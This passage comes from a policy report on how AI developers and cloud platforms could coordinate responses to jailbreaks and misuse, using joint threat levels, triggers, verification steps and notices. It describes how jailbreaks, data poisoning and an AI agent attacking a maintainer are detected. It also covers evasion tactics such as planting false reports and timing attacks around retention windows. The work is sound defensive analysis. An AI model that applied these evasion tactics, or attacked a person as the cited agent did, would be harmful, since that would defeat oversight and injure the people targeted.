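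US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, has a public scoring tool based on the government's method, the *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*. The user picks an option in each of several categories, such as the effect on the victim's operations, and the tool calculates a score. US-CERT warns that the tool counts an unanswered category as zero and that the score is inaccurate until the user has answered them all. AI companies could easily make the same mistake of counting missing information as zero. If a platform keeps no prompts for some customers, it should report that it doesn't know whether they used a jailbreak, because a zero would make the situation look safer than anyone has reason to believe.

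US-CERT also recommends that organisations adapt the options and values to their own needs. This is good advice for a company sorting its own incidents, but if a developer and three platforms each adapted a shared scale, the same label would soon mean different things at different companies.

### Why capability thresholds don't coordinate companies

Developers already have capability thresholds, but each one sets off decisions inside a single company. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) credits the policies that set these thresholds with clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and firm commitments to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards. Yet a platform may know that OpenAI has rated a model "High" without knowing what OpenAI would do if a criminal group were misusing that model, or what OpenAI would expect the platform to do.

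Mengesha argues that companies therefore have to show one another both their triggers and how they would get from a signal to an action. Otherwise they will have the most important conversations for the first time during a crisis. The phone calls of 12 June between Anthropic and the government are a good example.

Thresholds would be awkward as shared signals even if companies explained them better. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that people keep finding new vulnerabilities and patching old ones, so a capability that is advanced today may later be routine defensive practice. A developer may therefore have to revise a threshold even when no attack is under way.

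Companies also have a reason to hold back if they don't know what the others will do. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change, in which players could contribute to a common effort to avoid a catastrophe. When they were uncertain where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Each player doubted that the others would contribute enough. Similarly, a platform that restricts a model on its own may lose customers to competitors without stopping the attacker, who can easily move to another channel.

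The comparison is imperfect because a developer and three cloud companies have contracts, lawyers and regular contact, so they should find it easier to cooperate than strangers in an experiment. But uncertainty about the other companies is the part of the problem they can fix most easily, by telling one another their plans.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a list of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act and what they would do. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies might also put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

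A developer and its platforms could try shared threat levels on a small scale without waiting for a public authority. If a platform writes that it will restrict accounts within 24 hours of a verified report, but the developer has assumed it will act within one hour, they would discover the difference in a meeting before it caused harm.

Mengesha also cites two international precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear events gives countries a common vocabulary, so they don't have to negotiate terms during an accident. The International Health Regulations require countries to report signs of a health emergency within a set time. Mengesha acknowledges that countries have promised more under those regulations than they have been able to carry out, and that companies could likewise file impressive plans that they can't or won't follow. The registry remains a proposal,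 and the case for it rests mostly on analogies with other fields. Even so, regular exercises would expose some of those plans, while partners have no similar way to check whether a company will act on its internal thresholds.

### An illustrative joint scale

The scale below is the author's own illustration. No company has adopted it, and the time limits are only plausible starting points.

Level 0 has to allow for some successful jailbreaks, because otherwise no model would ever be at level 0. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

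Level 1 is the low level that the 2011 terrorism alerts lacked. Any company can declare it on weak evidence because it affects customers very little. In June, Fable 5 went straight from normal service to the equivalent of level 3. Under this scale, Amazon's report would have put the model at level 1 while the companies tested the technique. They would have needed evidence of use or of a much larger capability gain to raise the level.

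Levels 1 and 2 expire unless someone renews them, so nobody has to take the blame for lowering them. Level 3 has frequent reviews but doesn't expire automatically, because a missed review shouldn't be enough to return a dangerous model to service.

| Level | Situation | Evidence required | Who may declare it | Developer's duties | Platforms' duties | Expiry or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
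| 0: Routine | Ordinary attempts at misuse, and the safeguards are mostly holding | None | Nobody; this is the normal state | Watch its own channel and rate new jailbreaks | Watch their own channels and keep emergency contacts up to date | Review the definitions every six months |
| 1: Joint monitoring | Serious misuse is possible but unconfirmed | One credible report, or a pattern of misuse signals | Any one company | Test the report and describe the technique to the platforms | Search their records and report what they find, including what they can't see | Expires after 14 days unless a company renews it with reasons |
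| 2: Restriction on all channels | Someone is using a serious jailbreak, or is about to | Verified evidence of the jailbreak's effect, and of its use or likely use | The developer and at least one platform together | Tighten the safeguards and work on a fix | Apply the agreed restrictions and confirm that they work | Review every three days; falls to level 1 after 14 days unless renewed |
| 3: Withdrawal of the model | Severe harm is likely, and restrictions can't prevent it | Verified evidence of the danger, and of why level 2 isn't enough | A named senior executive at the developer, after consulting the platforms | Stop serving the model and tell every platform to do the same | Close every route to the model, including resellers, and confirm closure | Review every day; no automatic expiry |

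## Setting triggers and verifying a report

On the illustrative joint scale, a company needs a "credible report" to declare level 1 and "verified evidence" to declare level 2. An engineer looking at 12 flags late at night can't tell from those phrases whether to wake anyone. The companies therefore also need *triggers* and a procedure for checking whether a report is true. Triggers are conditions the companies agree on in advance that require them to change the level or consider changing it.

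AI companies have written such conditions poorly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and no developer reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, and the policies often left unclear who made the final decision. The scores cover only written policies, so some companies may behave better than their scores suggest, but a partner can't plan around practices that aren't written down.

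### Grave events, patterns and outside reports

A *grave event* is serious enough to act on before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose three:

- A model has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained system), and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained.
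- The developer can't confirm that it is able to correct its system or shut it down.

In each case there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the threat and the harm it causes. A developer may know that its model weights were stolen but never learn what the thieves did with them. California's AI safety law, SB 53, treats such a theft as a critical safety incident only once it has led to harm such as death or injury. International health rules are stricter and require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

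A *pattern* is a set of events, each too minor to act on alone. Gomez and colleagues group incidents that share a root cause and fall within a set period. The period is about 30 days for incidents involving the same model or component, 60 days for those involving the same kind of deployment or users, and 90 days for the same harmful behaviour in different models. The periods get longer because evidence from several companies takes longer to accumulate.

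These periods conflict with data retention limits. If the companies delete prompts after 30 days, most of the evidence for a pattern that takes 90 days to emerge will be gone by the time it is visible. They could reduce the problem by keeping flag counts longer than prompts, but they would also need a way to reopen old cases. When Gomez and colleagues examined a Russian influence campaign, the chain of linked incidents broke whenever the next incident came after the period had ended. An attacker could exploit the same gap by pausing for 31 days.

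An *outside report* covers what the companies' own systems can't detect. The Pravda network, a group of more than 280 websites, published Kremlin-aligned disinformation for AI models to absorb during training. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors found it, while no developer's systems showed any sign of it. A developer and its platforms could take an afternoon to go through an incident stage by stage and ask who could observe what, and when, as Gomez and Machado recommend in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*

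The conditions below are illustrations. Each contains something that engineers at two companies could check and agree on.

| Trigger | Illustrative condition | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Grave event | The model has given expert-level help with a biological weapon | Provisional level 2 or 3 while the companies verify it |
| Pattern | Accounts that share a payment card collect ten flags for one type of harm in 30 days | Pool the evidence and estimate the probability of misuse |
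| Outside report | A researcher, customer or victim describes something that the companies can test | Level 1 while they test it |

### Eight checks and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues put their triggers into a flowchart for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An incident can end in escalation, which mobilises other countries, in an alert, which mainly informs them, or in no action. The checks run in this order:

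1. Was AI a cause? If not, take no action. If the evidence is weak, keep the case open and look for more.
2. Is the AI system in scope?
3. Has a grave event occurred? If so, escalate immediately.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If so, assess the linked incidents together from here on.
5. Has harm of a recognised kind reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
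6. Does containing the incident or responding to its spread require other countries to act? If so, escalate.
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, escalate.
8. Was there a near miss that could have been severe, and could the same failure affect other systems? If so, issue an alert.

Grave events come before the harm check so that nobody has to wait for victims, and patterns come before it so that small harms can be counted together.

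Gomez and colleagues tried the checks on ten real incidents.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage by GTG-1002 using Claude Code | Escalate | Severity of harm |
| Sexualised images of real people made with xAI's Grok | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Russian influence campaign | Escalate | Severity of harm |
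| Pravda network's poisoning of training data | Escalate | Severity of harm |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a service for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Alert | Near miss |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | No action | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israeli military targeting systems | No action | Outside the scope |
| School shooting in Canada by a user whom OpenAI had flagged | No action | AI not a cause |

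The severity check worked worst for the Grok images and the psychological harm. The scale measures tangible damage, so it doesn't capture distress or loss of dignity well, and it doesn't account for victims being children. At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 images an hour, yet the detailed results put the combined harm at level 3. Gomez and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the severity check caught this case, but in the detailed results, which are more convincing, only the spread to a dozen countries led to escalation.

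Psychological harm is also a problem because it has no beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. Such harm always meets the test for spreading across borders, so it would stay escalated forever. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise instead, as banks do with fraud losses. The same approach suits jailbreak attempts, which never stop but can suddenly increase.

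In the Moltbook case, security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and could have taken 1.5 million access tokens. The company secured it within hours, so the actual harm was low and only the near-miss check caught the incident. The ricin plot is more troubling because the response depended on a single unknown fact. The accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and there was no public evidence that he had used AI, so the outcome was no action, the weakest response. Confirmation that AI had helped make the ricin would have led to the strongest, immediate escalation. Gomez and colleagues ask whether such cases need a "hold for investigation" status. Level 1 on the joint scale can serve that purpose.

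Gomez and colleagues propose that no domain be out of scope, but they dismissed potentially the most severe of the ten cases because it was military. In the Canadian shooting case, OpenAI had closed the user's account over violent content but had not alerted the police, because it judged that the risk didn't meet its threshold. The flowchart ends at the first check because AI didn't cause the shooting, but a threat level should depend more on what the company had seen than on whether its model was a cause.

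The researchers chose the ten incidents and applied the checks themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some steps differently. Few of the incidents clearly deserved no response, so the exercise provides little evidence about false alarms.

### How far the checks suit two companies

A developer and a platform could follow almost the same order of checks. They could also adapt the sixth check by replacing countries with channels and asking whether an actor cut off from one channel could still reach the model through another.

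But the bar for action is too high for platforms. In the invented case, an actor has collected 12 flags on three accounts that share a payment card. The accounts form a pattern, but there is no grave event, known victim, spreading harm or near miss, so the flowchart leads to no action. Even GTG-1002 qualified only because its intrusions had done severe harm. A bar this high may be reasonable before involving several governments, but a platform can reasonably act on weaker evidence because it can restrict an account within minutes and restore it later.

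Gomez and colleagues also recommend that when an incident's consequences are uncertain and may be irreversible, officials rate it highly at first and lower the rating as they learn more. The idea comes from the environmental economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping options open until better information arrives has value. Assuming the worst is a good rule for joint monitoring but a poor one for withdrawing a model. An official who overrates an incident mostly wastes other officials' time, while a developer that overrates one and withdraws its model cuts off every customer, and some of that damage may also be irreversible.

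### Early warning across developers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a two-layer system to detect danger building up across several developers, much as bank regulators watch for risks that no single bank can see.

The first gets reports to people who can act on them. Finders, such as a developer's own testers or independent researchers, send reports to a coordinator, who sorts them by severity and passes them to groups of defenders with prepared plans. The coordinator also looks for links between reports, for example when the same class of jailbreak works on models from two or more developers within one reporting period. That signal would also be useful in a joint scheme, and a platform that sells models from several developers might be the first to notice it.

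The second layer tightens controls as risk grows. One of its three measures, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

Here $C$ is the effective computing power used to train the model, and $A$ and $R$ are its autonomy and reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A very capable model in a sealed test environment would score close to zero because its reach is close to zero. Mehta therefore sets a minimum $R$ for powerful models. Guru and colleagues add their scores because of the same weakness of multiplication. The other two measures assess how much expert testing a model has had and how consistently it behaves safely under attack. A model that does badly on them would face more testing, tighter isolation or slower deployment.

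Mehta updates these requirements using recent averages, because companies can easily time their releases around a fixed threshold. A single alarming test result can still tighten the controls immediately. A developer and its platforms could do the same by comparing each week's flags with the recent average and responding immediately to a grave event, whatever the average is.

The rest transfers less well. Mehta limits the first version to systems that developers use internally, so it excludes the channels customers use to reach a model. The measures describe a model and its testing, so they are closer to capability thresholds than to evidence of misuse. They are also untested, and some of the weights are placeholders.

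Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security receive the reports in the United States, although it has no power to require them. The Bureau ran the export controls on Fable 5, and developers might hesitate to send it early warnings that it could use against them. Mehta takes that danger seriously and proposes legal limits on how officials use the data, along with an expiry date for the arrangement. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which describes similar roles, also prefers a government coordinator but says a non-governmental one may be possible. A neutral private body would be easier to set up for a handful of companies that have contracts with each other.

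### How likely misuse has to be

Neither proposal settles how sure the companies must be before they act. That depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the misuse is real, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of failing to act on real misuse. If the companies act, their expected cost is $(1-p)C_F$. If they don't, it is $pC_M$. Acting is the cheaper choice when

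$$pC_M > (1-p)C_F, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

A measure may harm innocent customers even when the misuse is real. The formula still works if $C_M$ is the net loss from doing nothing, which is the harm the measure would have prevented minus the harm it would have caused.

In the running case, suppose the companies have reviewed 100 earlier groups of accounts with a similar pattern and found real misuse in 30 of them, so the pooled evidence gives a 30% probability of misuse. Suppose they have also agreed on the cost ratios in the table. Each measure's expected costs are in units of its own $C_F$, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows.

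| Measure | $C_F : C_M$ | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint monitoring (level 1) | 1:20 | 4.8% | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| Restricting the linked accounts (level 2) | 1:4 | 20% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Withdrawing the model (level 3) | 1:1 | 50% | 0.7 | 0.3 |

At 30%, monitoring and restriction are justified, but withdrawal is not. The companies should go to level 2, restrict the three linked accounts, and leave the model available to everyone else.

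Withdrawal has the highest threshold partly because it would disrupt so many customers. It would also add little once the three accounts were restricted. The companies should compare each measure with the next milder one. Otherwise, they would credit withdrawal with preventing harm that restricting the accounts could have prevented with less disruption.

### When the costs are wrong

Nobody knows these costs precisely, so it helps to work out how wrong they can be before the answer changes. At a probability of 30%, acting and not acting cost the same when

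$$\frac{C_M}{C_F} = \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 2.3$$

The companies should take any measure whose ratio is higher than this. For monitoring, they put $C_M$ at 20 times $C_F$, so monitoring would still be right even if they had overestimated the ratio eightfold. For restriction, they put it at 4 times, and an overestimate by a factor of two would change the decision. Suppose restriction would prevent only half as much net harm because the actor would move to another developer's model, as Zhipu's staff did. $C_M$ would then be only twice $C_F$, the threshold would rise to 33%, and the companies should stay at level 1.

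The error could also go the other way. If the likely target were a hospital network, and withdrawing the model would prevent net harm three times as great as the harm it causes, the threshold would fall to 25% and the formula would favour withdrawal. Level 3 on the joint scale also requires verified evidence that level 2 isn't enough, so a single inflated estimate can't take a model offline.

Two companies can also agree about the evidence but disagree about how bad each kind of error would be. A developer worried about its reputation might use a ratio of 1:8, which gives a threshold of 11%, while a platform worried about losing customers might use 1:2, which gives 33%. If both put the probability at 30%, the developer would restrict the accounts and the platform wouldn't. They should settle the ratios in advance, before either has a particular customer in mind. This would also require them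 to state how much risk they accept, which Stelling and colleagues found developers rarely do.

Both companies will be tempted to set $C_M$ too low, because most of the damage from a cyberattack falls on the victim. If they count only their own losses, they will wait too long.

The probability is also uncertain. If 30 of 100 earlier cases were misuse, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 40%, entirely between the thresholds for restriction and withdrawal. If only 10 earlier cases were available and 3 were misuse, the interval would run from about 7% to 65%. The formula would give the same answer, since both estimates are 30%, but verification would be much more likely to overturn the answer based on 10 cases.

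### Checking the report

The example procedure below is for a report from outside, but most of it also applies to a pattern the companies find on their own. They can declare level 1 before they start the procedure, because level 1 is meant to give them time to check.

Companies start verifying a report by authenticating the sender. If a message claims to come from a platform's security team, the developer should call the team on a number it already has, not one given in the message. The call confirms who sent the report but not that the report is accurate, since an honest sender can be mistaken. Companies shouldn't discard anonymous reports, because they can test whether a reported technique works without knowing who sent it.

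Next they preserve the evidence, which is urgent when the companies delete prompts after 30 days. In the running case, the first flagged request may be deleted the day after the pattern is complete. Each company should put a hold on its own four requests and any surrounding traffic it has, and record which versions of the model and classifier were in use at the time. The contracts have to allow such holds. Each company can also compute a *hash* of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and send only the hash to the others. The prompts then stay where they are, but nobody can change them later without being detected.

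The reviewers then try to reproduce the finding on the same version of the model with the same safeguards. Models give varying answers, so a few failures prove little. If a jailbreak works once in 20 attempts, the chance that ten attempts all fail is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

A reviewer who stopped there would call a real jailbreak false more than half the time. The reviewer would need 59 attempts to bring the chance of this error below 5%. A jailbreak with a low success rate can still be harmful, because attackers can easily make hundreds of attempts.

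A report of a pattern may contain no jailbreak to reproduce, because the model may normally answer each request. The reviewers have to put the requests in chronological order and check whether together they form an attack. If platforms A and B can't share their prompts, their staff can describe each request by its technique in the ATT&CK catalogue and the type of system it concerns. Four requests about scanning a brand of firewall, four about exploiting it and four about stealing passwords from it would look very different from 12 unrelated coding questions.

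The reviewers then test the technique on weaker models to see whether it gives an attacker anything new, which was the purpose of the tests on eight models in the Fable 5 case. They also test it on the other channels to see how far the problem extends. Each company should run the same test on its own channel, since the classifiers may differ. If the technique fails on one channel, the reviewers should find out why before they declare that channel safe, because the channel may just be running an older version of the model.

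Finally, a second reviewer repeats the important steps before seeing the first reviewer's conclusions. For example, two people can separately assign CJS scores to the same jailbreak and then compare their reasons.

### Reviewers with something to gain

The second reviewer is most useful if they work for a different organization from the first. A developer benefits when a flaw in its own model is rated low. A platform may prefer a low rating to keep its customers, or a high one if it sells a competing model they might switch to. A researcher who earns a bounty for serious flaws has a reason to rate them highly. These incentives don't make anyone's findings false, but no company should be the only judge of a question in which it has a large stake.

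One company can easily end up in every role. In the GTG-1002 case, as Gomez and colleagues point out, Anthropic developed the model, detected the campaign, investigated it and published the results. A second reviewer from another department may not be enough. Seven of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Mehta proposes that the defenders be independent of the developer whose report they receive, and that a developer's staff withdraw from cases in which the developer has an interest. The companies could get similar independence by choosing two or three outside reviewers in advance, signing confidentiality agreements with them, and giving them test access. If the companies waited for an emergency, each side would probably suggest people who already agreed with it.

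### Planted reports

Some false reports will be deliberate. A competitor might want a model restricted during an important sales period, or an attacker might want a victim's security team to lose its AI tools just before a break-in. Someone could also send a report to learn which evidence makes the companies react.

Verification catches many of these attempts, because a made-up jailbreak won't work when tested. A planted pattern is harder to detect, since the requests really exist. Someone with a company's stolen API key could send enough suspicious requests to get its account restricted, so reviewers should reach the customer through contact details they already have before deciding the customer is responsible. They should also tell the sender of a report as little as possible about how the companies responded.

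An attacker can also overwhelm the scheme with false reports. Suppose that 10 of every 100 unauthenticated reports are true. That 10% is above the 4.8% threshold for joint monitoring, so such a report is enough to justify it. If the attacker adds 200 fakes, only 10 in 300 are true, or 3.3%, and a report alone no longer justifies monitoring. Authentication prevents this by separating reports from known senders, whose record the companies can track, from all others. For the others, the companies can require a working demonstration, which is hard to fake 200 times.

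### Provisional levels

Full verification may take days, but an attacker may need only hours. A *provisional level* lets the companies act on the probability alone, as long as they then verify the evidence within a fixed time. On the joint scale, a provisional level 2 could last three days, until the first scheduled review. If the companies have verified the evidence by then, it becomes an ordinary level 2. If not, it falls to level 1, and they can't declare another provisional level 2 without new evidence. This prevents them from restricting a customer indefinitely on suspicion alone.

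The time limit also makes it easier to justify acting early, because wrongly restricting a customer for three days does less harm than doing so for two weeks. If it does half as much harm, and the attack would do most of its damage in those three days, the ratio of harm from a wrongful restriction to harm from a missed attack changes from 1:4 to about 1:8. The threshold for acting then falls from 20% to 11%.

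In the running case, the 30% estimate justifies a provisional level 2 on the three linked accounts, but quite modest evidence could change the decision. If a security firm confirmed that the accounts belonged to its testers, that would close the case. A finding twice as likely if the customer is innocent as if he is an attacker would reduce the probability of an attack to about 18%, below the ordinary threshold for restriction. A finding three times as likely if he is an attacker would raise it to about 56%, above the threshold for withdrawing the model, but the companies would have no reason to withdraw it if restricting the three accounts had stopped the attacker.

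## Declaring a level and notifying others

In the running case, the companies put the chance of misuse at 30%, which is enough for a provisional level 2. One of them still has to declare that level and notify the other two while the actor is still working. They may also have to tell people outside the scheme, such as a regulator or the likely victim.

### Who may declare a level

Each company can already restrict an account on its own channel under its own terms. Declaring a level is a bigger step because it also obliges the other company to act. The agreement could let either company declare a level alone, require both to agree, or let either declare one provisionally as long as the other confirms it within a fixed time.

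The choice is mostly between false alarms and missed attacks. Suppose a developer and a platform each mistake 5% of harmless cases for misuse and overlook 20% of real misuse, and that their mistakes are independent. If either may declare a level alone, one mistaken company is enough to cause a false alarm, which happens in

$$1-(1-0.05)^2 \approx 9.8\%$$

of harmless cases. Real misuse goes unanswered only if both companies overlook it, which happens in $0.2^2 = 4\%$ of cases. If both have to agree, false alarms fall to $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$, but now one company's oversight is enough to block a response, and they fail to answer $1-0.8^2 = 36\%$ of real misuse.

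| Rule | False alarms | Unanswered misuse | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either alone | 9.8% | 4% | Level 1 |
| Both together | 0.25% | 36% | Ordinary level 2 |
| Either provisionally, then both | 9.8% for up to three days, then 0.25% | 4% for up to three days, then 36% or less | Urgent level 2 |

The last figure should be well below 36% in practice, since the second company has better evidence when it decides, after three days of checking. The gaps between the rules also shrink if the companies use similar classifiers and so make the same mistakes.

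Level 1 is mild enough that many false alarms are acceptable. An ordinary level 2 can last 14 days and affects paying customers, so the illustrative scale requires the developer and at least one platform to agree to declare it. The provisional rule covers attacks that could end before a second company has read the evidence.

A provisional level 2 takes effect even if a company doesn't answer, and lapses to level 1 after three days unless someone confirms it. This avoids most of the problems with counting silence as consent or refusal. Counting it as consent could commit a platform with nobody on duty to two weeks of restrictions, and counting it as refusal would let the platform veto a level by not answering. Platform B can't block confirmation if platform A agrees, but the developer can, so the developer needs someone on duty at all hours with the authority to decide.

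On the illustrative scale, the decision to declare Level 3 belongs to a senior executive at the developer, who must consult the platforms but doesn't need their agreement. No platform should be able to keep a dangerous model on sale by withholding consent, or to remove it from competitors' services. The executive has a reason to hesitate, since withdrawal stops the model's revenue everywhere at once. The agreement could therefore let any platform demand a written answer within two hours, and a platform that found the answer unconvincing could still withdraw the model from its own channel.

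### What to put in the notice

An engineer who has never heard of the case should be able to start work within minutes of reading the notice. It needs to state:

- the level, whether it is provisional, and which model versions and channels it covers
- who declared it, when, and when it expires or comes up for review
- what triggered it, how far anyone has verified the evidence, and what is still unknown
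- the identifiers that each company needs to find the relevant accounts
- what each named company must do, and by when
- how to confirm receipt and whom to call
- who else may read it

The companies should leave prompts and outputs out of the notice, since many contracts restrict who may see them. They can also leave out customers' names and card numbers, because each platform can look up its own customer from a code. The sender should also omit the working text of any jailbreak, because dozens of people may read a notice in the first hour, and a leaked copy containing that text would raise the technique's discoverability score overnight. Reviewers need the text to test their own channels, but the sender can pass it to two or three of them separately.

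Details of how the classifiers caught the activity would help an attacker in the same way. The name of whoever reported the problem is rarely useful to the recipients, and a researcher may have asked for confidentiality.

The developer should state in the notice what it doesn't know, such as whether an attack succeeded. Otherwise, readers may assume that someone has checked.

### Limits on passing it on

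Security teams commonly mark sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The current version has four colours and a stricter form of amber.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipients' organisations who need to know |
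| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of those organisations who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipients' wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The difference between AMBER and AMBER+STRICT matters to a cloud company because AMBER lets it warn clients who need the information to protect themselves, and the person under investigation is one of its clients. AMBER+STRICT keeps the notice inside the companies. RED would be too narrow for most notices, because the duty officer who received one couldn't forward it to the engineer who restricts accounts.

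A level 3 notice has to reach resellers and customers, so the companies would probably need two versions, one with the evidence and a public one without it. AWS's short status notice on the withdrawal of Fable 5 is a good model for the public version.

The labels are a convention with no legal force of their own, so companies that want to penalise leaks have to write them into their contract. Even then, a court or regulator may require a recipient to disclose a notice. The labels also restrict only who sees the information, so the contract should limit how recipients use it. Otherwise, a platform's sales staff could use a security notice to find out which of its customers also buy from a competitor.

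In the running case, the developer could send this notice:

> This is notice 1 in case 12, marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT. The developer declared a provisional level 2 on day 31 at 02:10 UTC. The level falls to 1 on day 34 at 02:10 UTC unless a platform confirms it on verified evidence. Three accounts with card code 7F3A collected 12 cyber flags in days 1–30, four on each channel. The estimated probability of misuse is 30%, based on 100 earlier cases. It is unknown who is behind the accounts, whether this is an authorised test, and whether any attack has succeeded. By 04:10 UTC on day 31, the developer, platform A and platform B must each restrict their account with this code, preserve its records and confirm both. By 14:10 UTC that day, each must describe its four flagged requests by technique, without the prompts. Recipients must not mention the other channels to the customer. They should call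 the developer's duty officer on the number in the contact list.

The 30% figure discourages anyone at platform B from treating the customer as a proven criminal.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The companies wouldn't have to build every channel from scratch. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The six firms in its pilot are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the agreement already connects the two developers in this report's main examples with all three large cloud providers.

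The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories that its members' information-sharing agreement covers. *Vulnerabilities* include jailbreaks and other ways to bypass a model's safeguards. *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and members can share information about the people responsible. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biology or hacking.

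In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared material from all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the exchange also helped the Forum write guidance and build test data for cybersecurity and biology prompts that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. The Forum planned a pilot with AI companies that aren't members. These results are useful, but the Forum published no figures on how much members shared or how quickly, so outsiders can't tell whether the channel would work outside working hours.

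The running case may not fit the agreement well either. The actor set up his accounts openly and paid for them, and if the model simply answered his requests, there may be no jailbreak to share. Lawyers could dispute whether splitting an attack into harmless-looking pieces counts as manipulating the model. The agreement also restricts how recipients may use the information. The published list of permitted uses includes improving detection systems, profiling threat actors and preparing incident response plans, but it doesn't expressly include suspending a particular customer. A developer and its platforms would be wise to include that permission in their own contract.

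In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum tried to separate three activities that people often confuse. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* defines *information sharing* as a continuing, usually voluntary exchange that helps everyone prepare for future risks. *Incident reporting* is a formal notification to an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. *Incident response* is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, often under time pressure.

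A level 2 notice is incident response, because it calls for action within hours. But companies might send it through a channel built for information sharing, and the same facts might require one of them to file an incident report. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to reporting duties. The Forum's members would have to file those reports, so they benefit from this argument, but the incentive is real, because an engineer who expects every early warning to start a legal process will wait until she is certain.

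The companies can reduce the problem by having one person decide whether to notify the others and another decide whether the facts meet a legal definition. The duty officer sends the notice immediately, and a lawyer then makes the legal decision. The other companies don't have to wait for the lawyer, although the label on a message can't remove a duty to report.

### Channels to the US government

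In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an AI playbook for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the agency works with technology companies on cyber defence. The playbook encourages companies to voluntarily report attacks on AI systems, and vulnerabilities in them, to CISA. It includes checklists of what to send, asks for TLP labels and explains what the agency may do with the information. The checklists would be a sensible starting point for a notice, although the playbook concentrates on attacks against AI systems and is less useful when a customer uses a working model to attack someone else.

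In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan also called for an information sharing and analysis center for AI, or AI-ISAC. Many industries already have such centers, where companies exchange warnings about threats. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the AI-ISAC would be the first dedicated to a technology rather than an industry, and that it would probably help AI companies brief the government on threats. On 3 February, CISA's Nick Andersen said that a draft memo was going through the agencies but that there was no timetable, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). As of 26 November, the government does not appear to have announced a launch.

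IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* questions whether the country needs another centre. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, that nobody has set up centres for phishing or malware, and that existing centres already exchange warnings about AI. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, has an interest in keeping that role. The argument is quite persuasive for a hospital that wants to know what attackers are doing, but weaker for developers and platforms, which need to coordinate restrictions on a particular model.

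On 14 July 2026 the White House announced a different body, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI companies, cybersecurity firms and operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities would use it to coordinate their defences. The White House declined to name the participants. The Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes Gold Eagle's purpose as sharing the software vulnerabilities that advanced AI models find, so that companies don't duplicate one another's work.

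According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage Gold Eagle, which checks reports of flaws, removes duplicates and helps distribute patches. Companies still have to report active attacks through the existing channels. If investigators in the running case discovered that the actor had used the model to find an unknown flaw in a firewall, they could report it to Gold Eagle, but Gold Eagle wouldn't help them coordinate the restriction of his three accounts.

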